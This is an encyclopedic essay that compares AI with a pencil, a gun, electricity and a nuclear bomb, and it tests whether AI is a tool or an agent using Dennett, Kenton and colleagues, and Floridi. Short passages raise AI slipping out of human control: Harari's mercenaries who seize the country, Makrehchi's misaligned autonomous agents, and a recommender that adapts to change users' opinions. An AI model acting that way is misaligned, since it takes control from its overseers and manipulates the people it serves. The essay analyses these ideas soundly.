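# Tool analogies for AI: pencil, gun, electricity and nuclear bomb

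## What it means to compare AI with a tool

People who use a tool analogy for artificial intelligence (AI) treat AI as an instrument, such as a pencil, and draw conclusions about it from what they already know about that instrument. Four such analogies are common. If AI is like a pencil, it helps one person work faster or better. If it is like a gun, it gives its owner power over other people, and the result depends on the owner. If it is like electricity, nearly every industry will come to run on it. If it is like a nuclear bomb, a handful of holders could use it to overpower any rival or to kill on an enormous scale.

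Each of the four analogies stands for a type, and no single author proposed them as a set. The pencil represents most desk and workbench tools, including hammers, pens and calculators. Shaikh (2026), in *A new beginning*, a letter to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, calls AI tools the next step after the calculator, while Vanamölder and Vanamölder, in *Praise tools!*, use the circular saw and the cordless drill. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* uses the gun analogy, comparing the case for opening the most advanced AI models to everyone with a plan to arm all 8.3 billion people on Earth. Electricity represents a type that also includes fire and the internal combustion engine. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, names Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of the AI company OpenAI among those who make nuclear comparisons.

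People also argue over which of the four analogies fits AI. Dean, in *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, argues for the gun over the nuclear bomb, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, holds that nuclear analogies have led AI policy astray. Knowing what an analogy can prove helps in judging such disputes.

### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar thing, the source, and reaches a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), written by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives the form in three steps:

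1. The source S resembles the target T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature Q.
3. Therefore T has Q too, or something similar to Q.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable to suppose that living creatures inhabit them. The resemblances are real, but nobody has found life on those planets.

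John Maynard Keynes supplied useful terms for describing analogies in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse worked with the same ideas in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the features that source and target share, and the negative analogy is the features that only one of them has. The neutral analogy is the features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. When the source is a gun and the target is AI, the positive analogy includes the fact that a private person can get hold of either and hurt strangers with it. The negative analogy includes the fact that anyone with the files can copy a model almost for free, while nobody can copy a rifle that way. The neutral analogy includes whether licensing users would reduce the harm from AI, which is often the point the speaker wants to establish.

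Adding up shared features does not settle such a point. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a deliberately silly example. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that gives no reason to think congruent line segments do.

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner offered a better account of analogy, in which people carry over the relations between things but not the attributes of those things. Water in a pipe looks nothing like current in a wire, but a pressure difference drives water against the resistance of the pipe just as a voltage drives current against the resistance of the wire, and the two equations have the same form. People prefer to match whole systems of connected relations, especially causal ones, a preference Gentner calls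 systematicity. Once they have matched two systems, any relation found in the source but missing from the target becomes a candidate inference. In *Analogy* (2025), Gentner requires the reasoner to check that this inference fits the rest of the mapping and contradicts nothing already known about the target.

People often think of an analogy because of a surface resemblance. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked people to write persuasive analogies for scenarios that paralleled scenes in popular films they had seen. 70% of participants recalled and used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the surface resemblance was low. A chat window looks rather like a word processor, which may be one reason the pencil and similar tools come to mind so easily.

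Matching structure can also mislead, because an extra point of resemblance can weaken the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Present-day Mars is colder than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, so it matches Antarctica more closely. But ancient Mars was probably the better home for life, because cold hinders life.

Bartha's own account sets two conditions for such cases. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection within the source between the shared features and the feature one wants to infer. The second, potential for generalisation, requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. Hesse had required the connection to be causal, which is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares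 with laboratory electricity. Because pointed metal rods attracted laboratory electricity, he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that tied the twelve properties to this one, but the correlation was strong enough to justify an experiment, which was all he asked for.

### A worked example: electricity and productivity

A common argument is that AI will take decades to raise productivity (output per hour of work) because electricity did. The source is electricity, the target is AI, and the inferred feature is a delay of decades.

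The positive analogy is reasonable, since both technologies have uses in almost every industry and reward firms that reorganise around them. But breadth of use does not by itself explain a delay, so applying Bartha's first condition means looking at what caused the delay in the source. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American manufacturing saw its great jump in productivity only in the 1920s. For much of the time between, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. The gains were therefore delayed because factories had to reorganise, which depended on the slow replacement of buildings and machinery.

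The second condition is that this connection could hold for AI, and in part it does. The usability specialist Nielsen, in *How Big Is AI?*, expects companies to get the full value of AI only when they redesign whole workflows, and notes that large firms and government agencies adapt slowly. But AI also differs from electricity in critical ways. Electrification needed a new network of wires to every building, whereas AI reaches its users over existing data networks, and an office can change its software without waiting for its building to wear out. Nielsen adds that AI, unlike any earlier technology, can teach workers to use it, rewrite the procedures it must fit into and document its own installation, so the usual lag of decades may shrink.

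So the argument gives fair support to the claim that much of the gain will come only after organisations restructure, but poor support to the claim that this will take decades. In Gentner's terms, the relation between reorganisation and delay carries over, but the length of the delay is specific to factories around 1900. Other revolutions had quite different lags. By Nielsen's account, farming took roughly six thousand years to spread from the Levant to Denmark. Forecasting the lag for AI requires knowing how fast organisations can change now, and the history of electricity is of little help with that.

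### How much AI matters, and who decides

Anyone who compares AI with a tool takes a position on two separate questions: how much AI changes the economy, society or military power (its significance), and whether it can select actions in pursuit of a goal (its agency). The four comparisons imply very different levels of significance, but all of them place agency with a person, who writes with the pencil, aims the gun, switches on the current or orders the launch.

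The agreement has a long history in computing. In 1960 the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership in which people would set the goals and criteria, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* uses a newer name, "human-at-the-helm", for the view that AI is a tool and not a competitor or collaborator. Dominik Schlienger writes more bluntly in the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do* that the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand. If that is right, the dangers of AI lie in how people use it.

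In *If A Hammer Was Like AI…*, Axbom objects to the comparison by imagining a hammer that works like AI. It would estimate the carpenter's aim, tend to miss the nail and push for a different design, often without the carpenter noticing. The objection is about control, not the significance of AI. The carpenter would no longer decide everything the hammer did, even though it might matter no more to the economy than an ordinary one.

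People can easily confuse how much agency AI has with how much is at stake, because the two rise together in many familiar images of AI. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* describes a scale by Oster, McCaleb and Mishra that runs from tool through system, organism, human and superhuman to mythical being. The agency that people attribute to AI rises along the scale, and the moral and social stakes often rise too. The nuclear bomb does not fit on this scale because it has no agency, yet its stakes are as high as any.

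Nielsen's scale of importance also separates significance from agency, perhaps unintentionally. It has four points, ordered by the size of the gap between the new thing and unaided humans: computer technology, the great economic revolutions, biology and religion. For the next several decades, Nielsen places AI at the second point, as the fourth economic revolution after stone tools, farming and industry. On this view, people might in a century be to AI what dogs or ants are to people. Yet even at the religious end of the scale, where AI's significance is almost as high as it can be, Nielsen gives it no agency, comparing the most powerful AI with Mjölnir, the hammer of the Norse god Thor, which has no purpose without someone to wield it.

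That combination is coherent, but Nielsen gives little support for it. The same essay points out that every earlier tool required its user to understand how to do the job, whereas a user of AI only has to say what they want. Someone who states only the goal leaves the choice of steps to the system, which Thor never did with his hammer.

The table shows what a speaker usually implies by each comparison. The entries for the bomb cover the weapon, not nuclear power stations.

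| | Pencil | Gun | Electricity | Nuclear bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic significance** | Modest gains for each user | Small | Very large, in nearly every industry | Small |
| **Social significance** | Changes in study and office work | Large where guns are common | Very large, in daily life everywhere | Little from day to day, overwhelming if used |
| **Military significance** | Slight | Large in the hands of armies, small for one weapon | Large but indirect, through industry | Decisive |
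| **Who holds it** | Almost anyone | Private owners, police, armies | Utilities supply it, everyone uses it | Nine states |
| **How harm happens** | Careless or dishonest work | A person shoots, on purpose or by accident | Shocks, fires, blackouts | A leader orders a launch, or someone makes an error |
| **Policy it suggests** | Teach people to use it well | Licences, checks on buyers, punishment for misuse | Safety standards, investment, wide access | State control, treaties, inspections |

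The columns are not ranked by importance, because the ranking would change with the field. Electricity matters more than the nuclear bomb in the economy but less in war, so the question "how big is AI?" has no single answer until the speaker names the field.

### Many small harms or one large one

The columns for the gun and the bomb lead to opposite policies partly because of simple arithmetic. A rough formula for the harm to expect from misuse in a year is:

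expected harm = holders × chance of misuse per holder × loss per misuse

In an invented example, ten million gun owners each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the weapon and causing one death, so the expected number of deaths is 10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1 = 1,000. If ten people hold nuclear bombs, each with the same chance of misuse but ten million deaths per misuse, the expected number is 10 × 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 10,000, which is ten times as many deaths from one-millionth as many holders.

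Guns and bombs also differ in how much the yearly toll varies, which the averages don't show. If the gun owners act independently, the toll will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20, so a government can test whether a new law brings it down. With the bombs, about 999 years in 1,000 pass without a death, so even a long record without deaths is almost no evidence of safety.

The expected death toll for AI depends on which comparison supplies each factor. If AI has ten million holders, the same 1 in 10,000 misuse it, and each misuse kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is a million deaths. The image of very big guns for everybody conveys this mixture of wide access and heavy loss. Nuclear weapons have few holders for a physical reason. Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI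 models spread cheaply once a developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The formula is crude. It leaves out people who use the same technology for defence, and it treats holders as independent, although one state's bomb affects what its rivals do. It also counts only losses that start with a holder's misuse, so it excludes harm that no holder chose.

### Where the four stand among other analogies

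People compare AI with many things besides tools. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies and sorts them by theme: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. Maas also notes the policy issues that each analogy draws attention to.

Maas's atlas puts the four comparisons under separate frames. It groups "tool", the frame closest to the pencil, with the ways people relate to AI, and links it to issues of reliability and engineering. It groups the other three with the uses of AI. "Weapon" raises issues of the laws of war, proliferation and the risk of terrorist attacks. "Critical strategic asset", with nuclear weapons as the example, raises geopolitics and races between states. "Generally enabling technology", which includes electricity, raises industrial change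 and the distribution of income. But guns and power grids are also tools, and people who compare AI to them usually assume the same relation between AI and its users as people who compare it to a pencil.

The "weapon" frame is less clear than the others about who decides, because it covers both weapons of mass destruction and killer robots. A person chooses where a bomb goes, while a killer robot, as people usually imagine it, picks its own targets.

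Maas regards analogies as more or less suitable for a purpose rather than right or wrong. Makrehchi goes further and recommends using several at once, each with its own policies: nuclear technology for risk, with safety audits and incident reports; the Industrial Revolution for economic change, with retraining and competition policy; and the sequence of personal computer, internet and mobile phone for continuity, with protection against lost privacy and concentrated production. This is sensible as long as each analogy is used only for conclusions it can support. But Makrehchi's examples of nuclear-like risk include autonomous agents that act without alignment (against what people intend), which no bomb has ever done. Such agents and nuclear weapons are alike in how large and irreversible the loss could be, but we can learn little from the history of nuclear weapons about how a loss caused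 by these agents would start.

The closer entries in the atlas for that are "agent" and "autonomous system", which Maas files under how AI works. The issues listed with them include how a system responds to goals and incentives, what happens when many systems interact, whether people keep meaningful control, and who is accountable if they do not. None of these issues is listed with "tool", "critical strategic asset" or "generally enabling technology".

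## How a tool differs from an agent

An agent is anything that can select actions in pursuit of a goal. People who call AI "just a tool" usually mean that AI is not an agent, and that every decision belongs to whoever builds or uses it. The phrase is common, and so are complaints about it. Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, objects to the simple idea of tools behind it, and the post now ranks among the top two results for some Google searches on the subject. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) gives a typical version: as with rockets and medicines, what matters is who uses AI and how. That claim about good and bad uses rests on a claim about who decides, which one can set out as an argument:

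1. A tool selects neither its ends nor its actions.
2. AI is a tool.
3. Therefore, whatever AI does, a human decided it.

*The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse* (Crul, 2023) describes the view of tools behind the first premise. On this view, a tool is a passive thing that someone makes and an active person then uses. It has no desires, stays where its owner leaves it, and never tricks anyone.

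Even if both premises are true, they support only the weaker conclusion that whatever AI does is either a human decision or an accident. For example, when the head of a hammer flies off and breaks a window, the hammer hasn't selected anything, but nobody has decided to break the window either.

The phrase "a human decided it" is also ambiguous, because a person can decide on an act, on a goal, or only to use something. A passenger who orders a taxi chooses the ride and the destination, but does not decide that the driver will run a red light. Somebody chose to switch on every AI system now running, so "a human decided it" is almost always true if it means that a human decided to use AI. But people who say "just a tool" generally want to conclude that a human chose the act itself, because then anyone who controls the users also controls the results.

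### Aristotle's living tool

The word "tool" does not always rule out agency. In *Politics*, Aristotle divides instruments into living and lifeless ones. He classes a ship's rudder as a lifeless instrument of the pilot, the look-out as a living one, and slaves as living instruments of the master of a household. Aristotle uses this distinction to defend slavery, but one can accept it without accepting the defence. A look-out has to notice a rock, judge whether the ship will hit it and shout in time. He is useful to the pilot because he does this without the pilot's guidance.

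Aristotle imagines a shuttle that weaves and a plectrum that plays the lyre without a hand to guide them. He writes that if such instruments existed, master workmen would not need servants. So a self-moving shuttle would replace the weaver as well as the old shuttle.

The English word is just as broad. Hilarius Bookbinder points out in *Is AI a tool or are you?* that the Oxford English Dictionary lists a sense of "tool" for a person whom someone else uses for his own ends. I'll call anything that someone uses for their own ends a tool by role, whatever it can do by itself, and anything that selects no actions of its own a tool by nature. A pencil is a tool in both senses, while the look-out man is a tool only by role.

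If "tool" means a tool by role, the "just a tool" argument fails because its first premise is false, since the look-out man selects actions all day. If "tool" means a tool by nature, the first premise is true by definition, and the argument depends on whether AI systems really select no actions. People often defend the second premise by pointing out that humans built AI, own it, sell it and use it at work, but these facts are about role. Vanamölder and Vanamölder, who compare AI to a circular saw, urge users to take responsibility for the results. This is good advice, but it would be just as good for someone who manages a team of people. Anyone who shows that AI is a tool by role and concludes that it selects no actions has switched from one meaning of "tool" to the other.

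Aristotle held, as Crul explains, that natural beings have purposes of their own, whereas an artefact's purpose comes from its maker. Even if AI has only the purposes its makers gave it, it might still choose the steps towards them, and so might still be an agent. Breeders have shaped sheepdogs for many generations to serve the purposes of shepherds, and a sheepdog still picks its own path around the flock.

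People can also serve as tools. Salon reports that Cory Doctorow, in his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, takes the term "centaur" from automation theory, where it means a person assisted by a machine. A "reverse centaur" is a person directed by a machine, such as an Uber or Amazon driver whose pace is set by software. The software may select very little, but the worker is a tool by role because the worker serves the ends of the company behind the software.

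Hilarius Bookbinder reaches a similar result by proposing that a tool must increase its user's personal agency. A rake does this because the gardener clears the leaves faster and the work is still recognisably the gardener's. Morphine does it after surgery, but not once the patient is addicted. By this standard, a chatbot is no longer a tool for students who let it do all their thinking. The same essay also suggests that AI uses people to evolve, as a nest might be said to use birds to make more nests. This stretches the word "use", since a nest has no goals for the bird to serve.

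### The intentional stance

Deciding whether AI is a tool by nature requires a test of agency, and the names sellers give their products don't provide one. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes a lack of consensus about the word "agent" that grew worse once developers began calling very different applications "AI agents".

The best-known philosophical test for agency comes from Daniel Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). On this view, something is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve an objective. Someone could in principle predict a chess program's next move by tracing every current in the computer, but it is far quicker to assume that the program is trying to win and look for a good move. Assuming that a pencil is trying to stay on the desk is not useful, because friction and gravity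 already explain why it stays there.

The test does not require consciousness, and it allows for degrees, since an assumption can be more or less useful. Its weakness is that the answer depends partly on the observer. A child may find it useful to assume that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, while an electrician who knows the wiring does not need that assumption.

Behaviour can also fit an objective by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock does everything an agent trying to stop the water would do. A defender of Dennett can answer that describing the rock as trying adds nothing to a physical description of it. But that answer is harder to apply to a system with only two possible behaviours, because any description of the system is already so short that adding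 an objective hardly simplifies it.

### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets its price to make a profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

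Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

if it chooses right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

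if it chooses left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

A mouse that goes right is therefore doing the best it can, but so would a clockwork mouse that always went right. The following experiment tells them apart:

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, the square where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. A rule governs each of them, and the rule for the choice is the mouse's own.
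2. Change a rule outside the mouse, and give the mouse enough trials to learn of the change. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the two chances swap, and going left now gives the mouse a 0.70 chance of cheese.
3. See whether the mouse's own rule changes. The clockwork mouse keeps going right, while a mouse that is after the cheese starts going left. With the cheese back on the right, it would also start going left if the ice became so slippery that p fell to 0.25, because it would then usually slip into the right-hand square.
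4. Cut the link between the choice and its effects, for example by putting the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses. If its choice no longer responds to the position of the cheese, it had been responding for the sake of the result.
5. Cut the link between the square and the cheese, so that every square offers the same chance of cheese. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

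The last two steps identify what the mouse is after, as well as whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure of this kind finds every decision and goal in a system. One assumption is that the agent always chooses the best available option, which few real agents do.

A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if someone altered its heater to cool the room. It would keep turning the heater on in the cold, making the room colder still. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat counts as an agent if one includes the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good ones. The trained system usually does not adapt, because its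 rules stay fixed after training, but the training process does.

This traces a system's apparent goals back to the people who made it, which supports the "just a tool" argument convincingly for a thermostat, whose designer worked out each response in advance. The argument is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where people choose the rewards and an automatic process finds the behaviour. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal for a system that recommends content online. To stop it from pushing users towards extreme views, its designers would reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. An earlier analysis judged the design safe. But if developers build the user model from records of past users, as they commonly do, the system can still adapt to the way its recommendations change people's opinions, without anyone having decided that it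 should.

The causal test also depends on the observer, though in a different way from Dennett's. Whether it classes something as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the investigator includes, and too coarse a description can hide an agent. When a human and a robot want exactly the same thing, the test wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The robot still makes its own decisions, but as long as its goal matches the human's, the test cannot distinguish it from an extension of the human. Users may likewise see an AI system that always does what they want as a tool, whether or not it selects its own actions.

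### Agency without intelligence

*AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, treats systems such as ChatGPT as a new kind of agent rather than a new kind of mind. They solve problems and shape outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning", according to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a lecture summary from Moritz College of Law. For Floridi, AI has shown that a system can succeed at a hard task without intelligence, which people used to assume was necessary. He thinks that the many people who reject the idea of AI agents because AI understands nothing are missing the point.

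This view needs a standard of agency that does not mention the mind. In 2004, Floridi and J. W. Sanders offered one under which an agent must interact with its surroundings, act without constant direction from outside, and adapt.

Some critics argue that language models do not act alone. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, quotes Floridi's line "We have liberated agency from intelligence" and objects that ChatGPT is not a free-standing system. *Transforming Agency* (2024) likewise denies that language models are autonomous agents. It describes them as automata for conversation that change what their users can do, and warns against the idea of agency without intelligence.

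This criticism is stronger when the user does more. If a user reads every answer and decides what to do with it, the acting unit is plausibly the person and the program together, and it has all the person's intelligence. If the user states a goal and leaves, they contribute little to the steps that follow. Floridi's critics therefore have a stronger case about the chatbots of 2023 than about AI agents that work for hours.

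Floridi's claim that AI has no intelligence at all is more doubtful, given how many hard problems AI has since solved, but the test does not depend on it. If systems without understanding can be agents, a lack of understanding does not show that AI is a tool by nature.

### From the pencil to the AI agent

The table applies the three tests to seven examples, all of which are tools by role. In the column for Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat entry is their own judgment, and the other entries apply the definition to new cases.

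| | Does it help to assume a goal? (Dennett) | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | Does it interact, act undirected and adapt? (Floridi and Sanders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pencil** | No | No | No |
| **Thermostat** | Slightly | No, unless one includes its designers | It does not adapt |
| **Guided missile** | Yes, for a pilot trying to escape it | Usually not | It adapts very little |
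| **Sheepdog** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Hired driver** | Yes | Yes, to almost any change | Yes |
| **Chatbot** | Yes | Partly, if someone tells it about the change | Within a conversation, and only after a prompt |
| **AI agent** | Yes | Yes, on many kinds of task | Yes |

The tests can give different results for a guided missile. A pilot being chased by one does well to assume that it is trying to hit the plane, since it will follow every turn. But an ordinary missile fails the causal test, because its rule for following a target is as fixed as the thermostat's. If a mechanic had connected its fins backwards, it would steer away from the plane and keep doing so. A missile that measured how its fins were working and corrected for the fault would pass, but only for that one kind of change.

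A sheepdog can adapt to more changes than a simple tool can. If a flock learned to run towards it, a good dog would try something else after a few failures. The shepherd chooses the field and the pen but lets the dog choose where to run. Aristotle, who calls the ox "the poor man's slave", says that people use tame animals in much the same way as slaves. A hired driver can adapt to a closed road, a flat tyre or a passenger who feels sick, and can also be told about the change in advance.

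The chatbot's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so it resembles the trained systems that fail the causal test. But people can tell it about a change in words, as they would tell a driver. If a user adds that the answer will go straight to a ten-year-old, the chatbot adapts its answer. It may only be applying one enormous fixed rule to new input, but much the same is true of a driver's brain over a short journey, and few people would conclude that the driver selects nothing.

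An AI agent can work toward a goal without being told each step. A programmer might ask one to repair a faulty program. The agent reads the files, makes a change, runs the program, reads the error message and tries another repair. If someone has altered a save command so that it deletes the file instead, an agent that checks its work can notice the missing file and use another command. The programmer chose only the goal and may never learn what steps the agent took.

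Agency comes in degrees, and a system can have more of it in one respect than in another. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) proposes describing each system by a profile of five properties: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan and whether it can act for reasons. A missile, for example, has a great effect on the world but plans almost nothing, while a chatbot can write a long plan but can't carry it out without access to other software. Connecting the same model to a computer changes its profile, even though the model itself stays the same.

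So the second premise, that AI is a tool by nature, is defensible for a chatbot that answers a single question but false for an AI agent in the middle of a long task. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* argues instead that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within pre-programmed objectives and cannot reflect critically on themselves. This would be a good reason to deny that AI sets its own ultimate goals. But AI can still choose actions while pursuing objectives set by someone else, as a courier does when choosing a route. A lack of self-reflection does not show that AI selects no actions, which would have to be true for a human to have decided everything it does.

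### What Harari, Margaryan, Hickey and Huahai mean by "tool"

The two senses of "tool" explain much of the public dispute over AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent and not just another tool. He said that the user of an ordinary knife decides whether to cut salad or murder someone with it, but that AI is a knife that can make this decision by itself (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

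Harari's other example makes clear that he is talking about tools by nature. In World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a recording of the same session, he tells the largely legendary story of a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. Although they were the king's tools by role, the mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it for themselves. Harari says leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries but do not consider it when they bring in AI to fight their wars.

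His reason for calling AI an agent is weaker than his examples. "If they can think, they are agents," he says, and he suggests that AI thinks at least in the sense of putting words in order. But a system could put words in order without pursuing a goal. Adapting its actions to reach one would be better evidence of agency. His example of a knife that chooses between dinner and murder without instructions is also misleading, because most AI agents start with a task from a person and choose how to do it. A closer comparison would be a cook who is told to make dinner and might take the ingredients from a neighbour's kitchen.

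Harari had made the same claim earlier on the television programme *The Daily Show*, and Margaryan (2025) had called it erroneous in *AI is not an agent*. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and concludes that machines are tools because they cannot currently do these things. This is a claim about what machines are, but the definition is so demanding that a sheepdog would probably not qualify as an agent, even though it is not a tool in the way that a pencil is. Many things that select actions fall between a pencil and a reflective person, and Margaryan's test does not distinguish among them.

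Elsewhere in the article, "tool" refers to a role. Margaryan writes that AI is a tool that "should remain firmly under human control", and cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who want developers to build AI that helps people flourish and doesn't replace human agency. This recommendation would be unnecessary for a pencil. It only makes sense if AI could escape human control, so it fits better with Harari's view of what AI can do than Margaryan allows.

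Margaryan's argument about power is stronger. Following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, Margaryan writes that talk of AI as a rival takes agency away from individuals and gives it to machines, or "more accurately", to the people who design and control them. A company that blames its AI for a decision may be hiding a choice its managers made, which is a good reason to ask who built a system, who profits from it and who could have stopped it. But the same questions apply to someone who hires mercenaries, and mercenaries make their own choices, so the answers do not show that the system made none. A system can choose its own steps while a company controls what it is for, and the company may then have more to answer for.

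Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, and the programmer Huahai disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are tools. According to Huahai (2026), in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, Hickey argued in October 2026 that they are automation instead, because nobody can wield them. He held that using one lacks the intention, feedback, direction and expertise that go with a tool. Requiring that a tool be wielded makes his definition narrower than a definition by role or by nature. A dishwasher is a tool by role, since people use it to clean plates, and by nature, since it selects nothing, but nobody wields it. So one can agree with Hickey that AI is not a tool without agreeing with Harari that it is an agent.

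Huahai answers that automation can be part of a tool. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, and spreadsheets both do a great deal of work without supervision. People still use them as tools by choosing the inputs, checking the results and deciding what to do next. A programmer can treat a language model in the same way, by questioning its explanation of some code, testing the change it proposes and rejecting it if it fails. Huahai also argues that a language model can be unpredictable and still be a tool, because predictability is a quality of good tools rather than a requirement for all tools.

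Huahai is right that people can use a language model with skill, but this shows only that AI is a tool by role. Huahai grants that a model does not always do what its user says, but still considers it a tool. A sheepdog can also be a tool by role without always obeying. Having granted that models sometimes don't do what they are told, Huahai cannot also claim that a human decided whatever the model did. Huahai also dislikes expressions such as "go rogue" and "conspire" because they suggest human motives without evidence. The causal test avoids that problem because it looks only at how behaviour changes when its effects change.

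Huahai prefers to distinguish between wielding an instrument with skill and delegating work without enough understanding or oversight. The same model can be used either way. A programmer who reads and tests each change is wielding the model, while one who assigns it a task and accepts the result unread has delegated the work, including most of the decisions about how to do it.

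## The pencil: AI as an aid to one person's work

People who compare AI with a pencil expect modest gains for each user and harms no worse than those of careless or dishonest work. They usually also conclude that using AI, like using a pencil, should require no licence because the ordinary rules against fraud and plagiarism already cover its misuse, and that the finished page belongs to the person who wrote it.

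The claim about ownership has reached the American courts, and two studies of programmers give figures for the gains.

### Lanier's "a tool, not a creature"

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, an early developer of virtual reality, argued for the tool view in a *New Yorker* essay of April 2023. He recommends thinking of AI as "a tool, not a creature" in the essay's central passage, which Longreads reproduces in *There Is No A.I* (2023).

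Lanier calls treating AI as a tool the most pragmatic position, but he does not try to prove that AI lacks a mind. In a longer extract on downes.ca, he writes that he does not think his friends who expect a deeper intelligence to appear are wrong, but that nobody can be sure, so people can classify the software in different ways. He chooses "tool" because he thinks people who mythologise the technology are more likely to operate it badly. He agrees with the pencil analogy that people decide how the tool is used, but he thinks they could design or run this one badly enough to cause their own extinction.

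Jaron Lanier describes AI as made of people's work. TechCentral.ie reports that on the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's show, he compared a language model to Wikipedia, a huge document assembled from many people's writing. He added that the contributors to a model are less visible and far less willing. He was still making the argument in April 2026. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) describes a lecture in which he objected to talking about AI "as a thing" that does this or that. He also proposes "data dignity", under which people would be paid for what they contribute.

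This account fits the pencil less well than Lanier's slogan does, because a pencil contains nobody else's writing. If a language model is a collaboration among millions of people, someone who prompts it is more like the editor of an anthology than a writer, and has a weaker claim to be the only author of the result. Lanier's proposal to pay the contributors depends on the result being partly their work.

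USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, which sets out data dignity, says that describing AI as a collaboration is technically equivalent to describing it as a new entity. The collaboration description is less useful for predicting what the software will do, even if the two are equivalent as accounts of what it is made of. Knowing that people wrote an AI agent's training data does little to help a programmer predict whether the agent will delete a file.

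### Who counts as the author

In copyright cases, courts have to decide whether a person made a work or merely caused a machine to make it, a question that first arose with the camera. In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies without his permission. When Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph has no author because a camera only records what is in front of it. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court ruled for Sarony, finding that the picture came from his own conception because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted. The Court left open whether copyright also protects an ordinary photograph taken without such choices.

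In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office applied similar reasoning to AI, distinguishing AI that helps a person create a work from AI that stands in for human creativity. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains that authors who use AI only for assistance keep their copyright. When AI generates the material, copyright requires that a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). An artist who gives the system her own drawing can claim copyright in whatever remains visible of it in the output, and someone who creatively arranges or alters the output can claim the arrangement or the changes.

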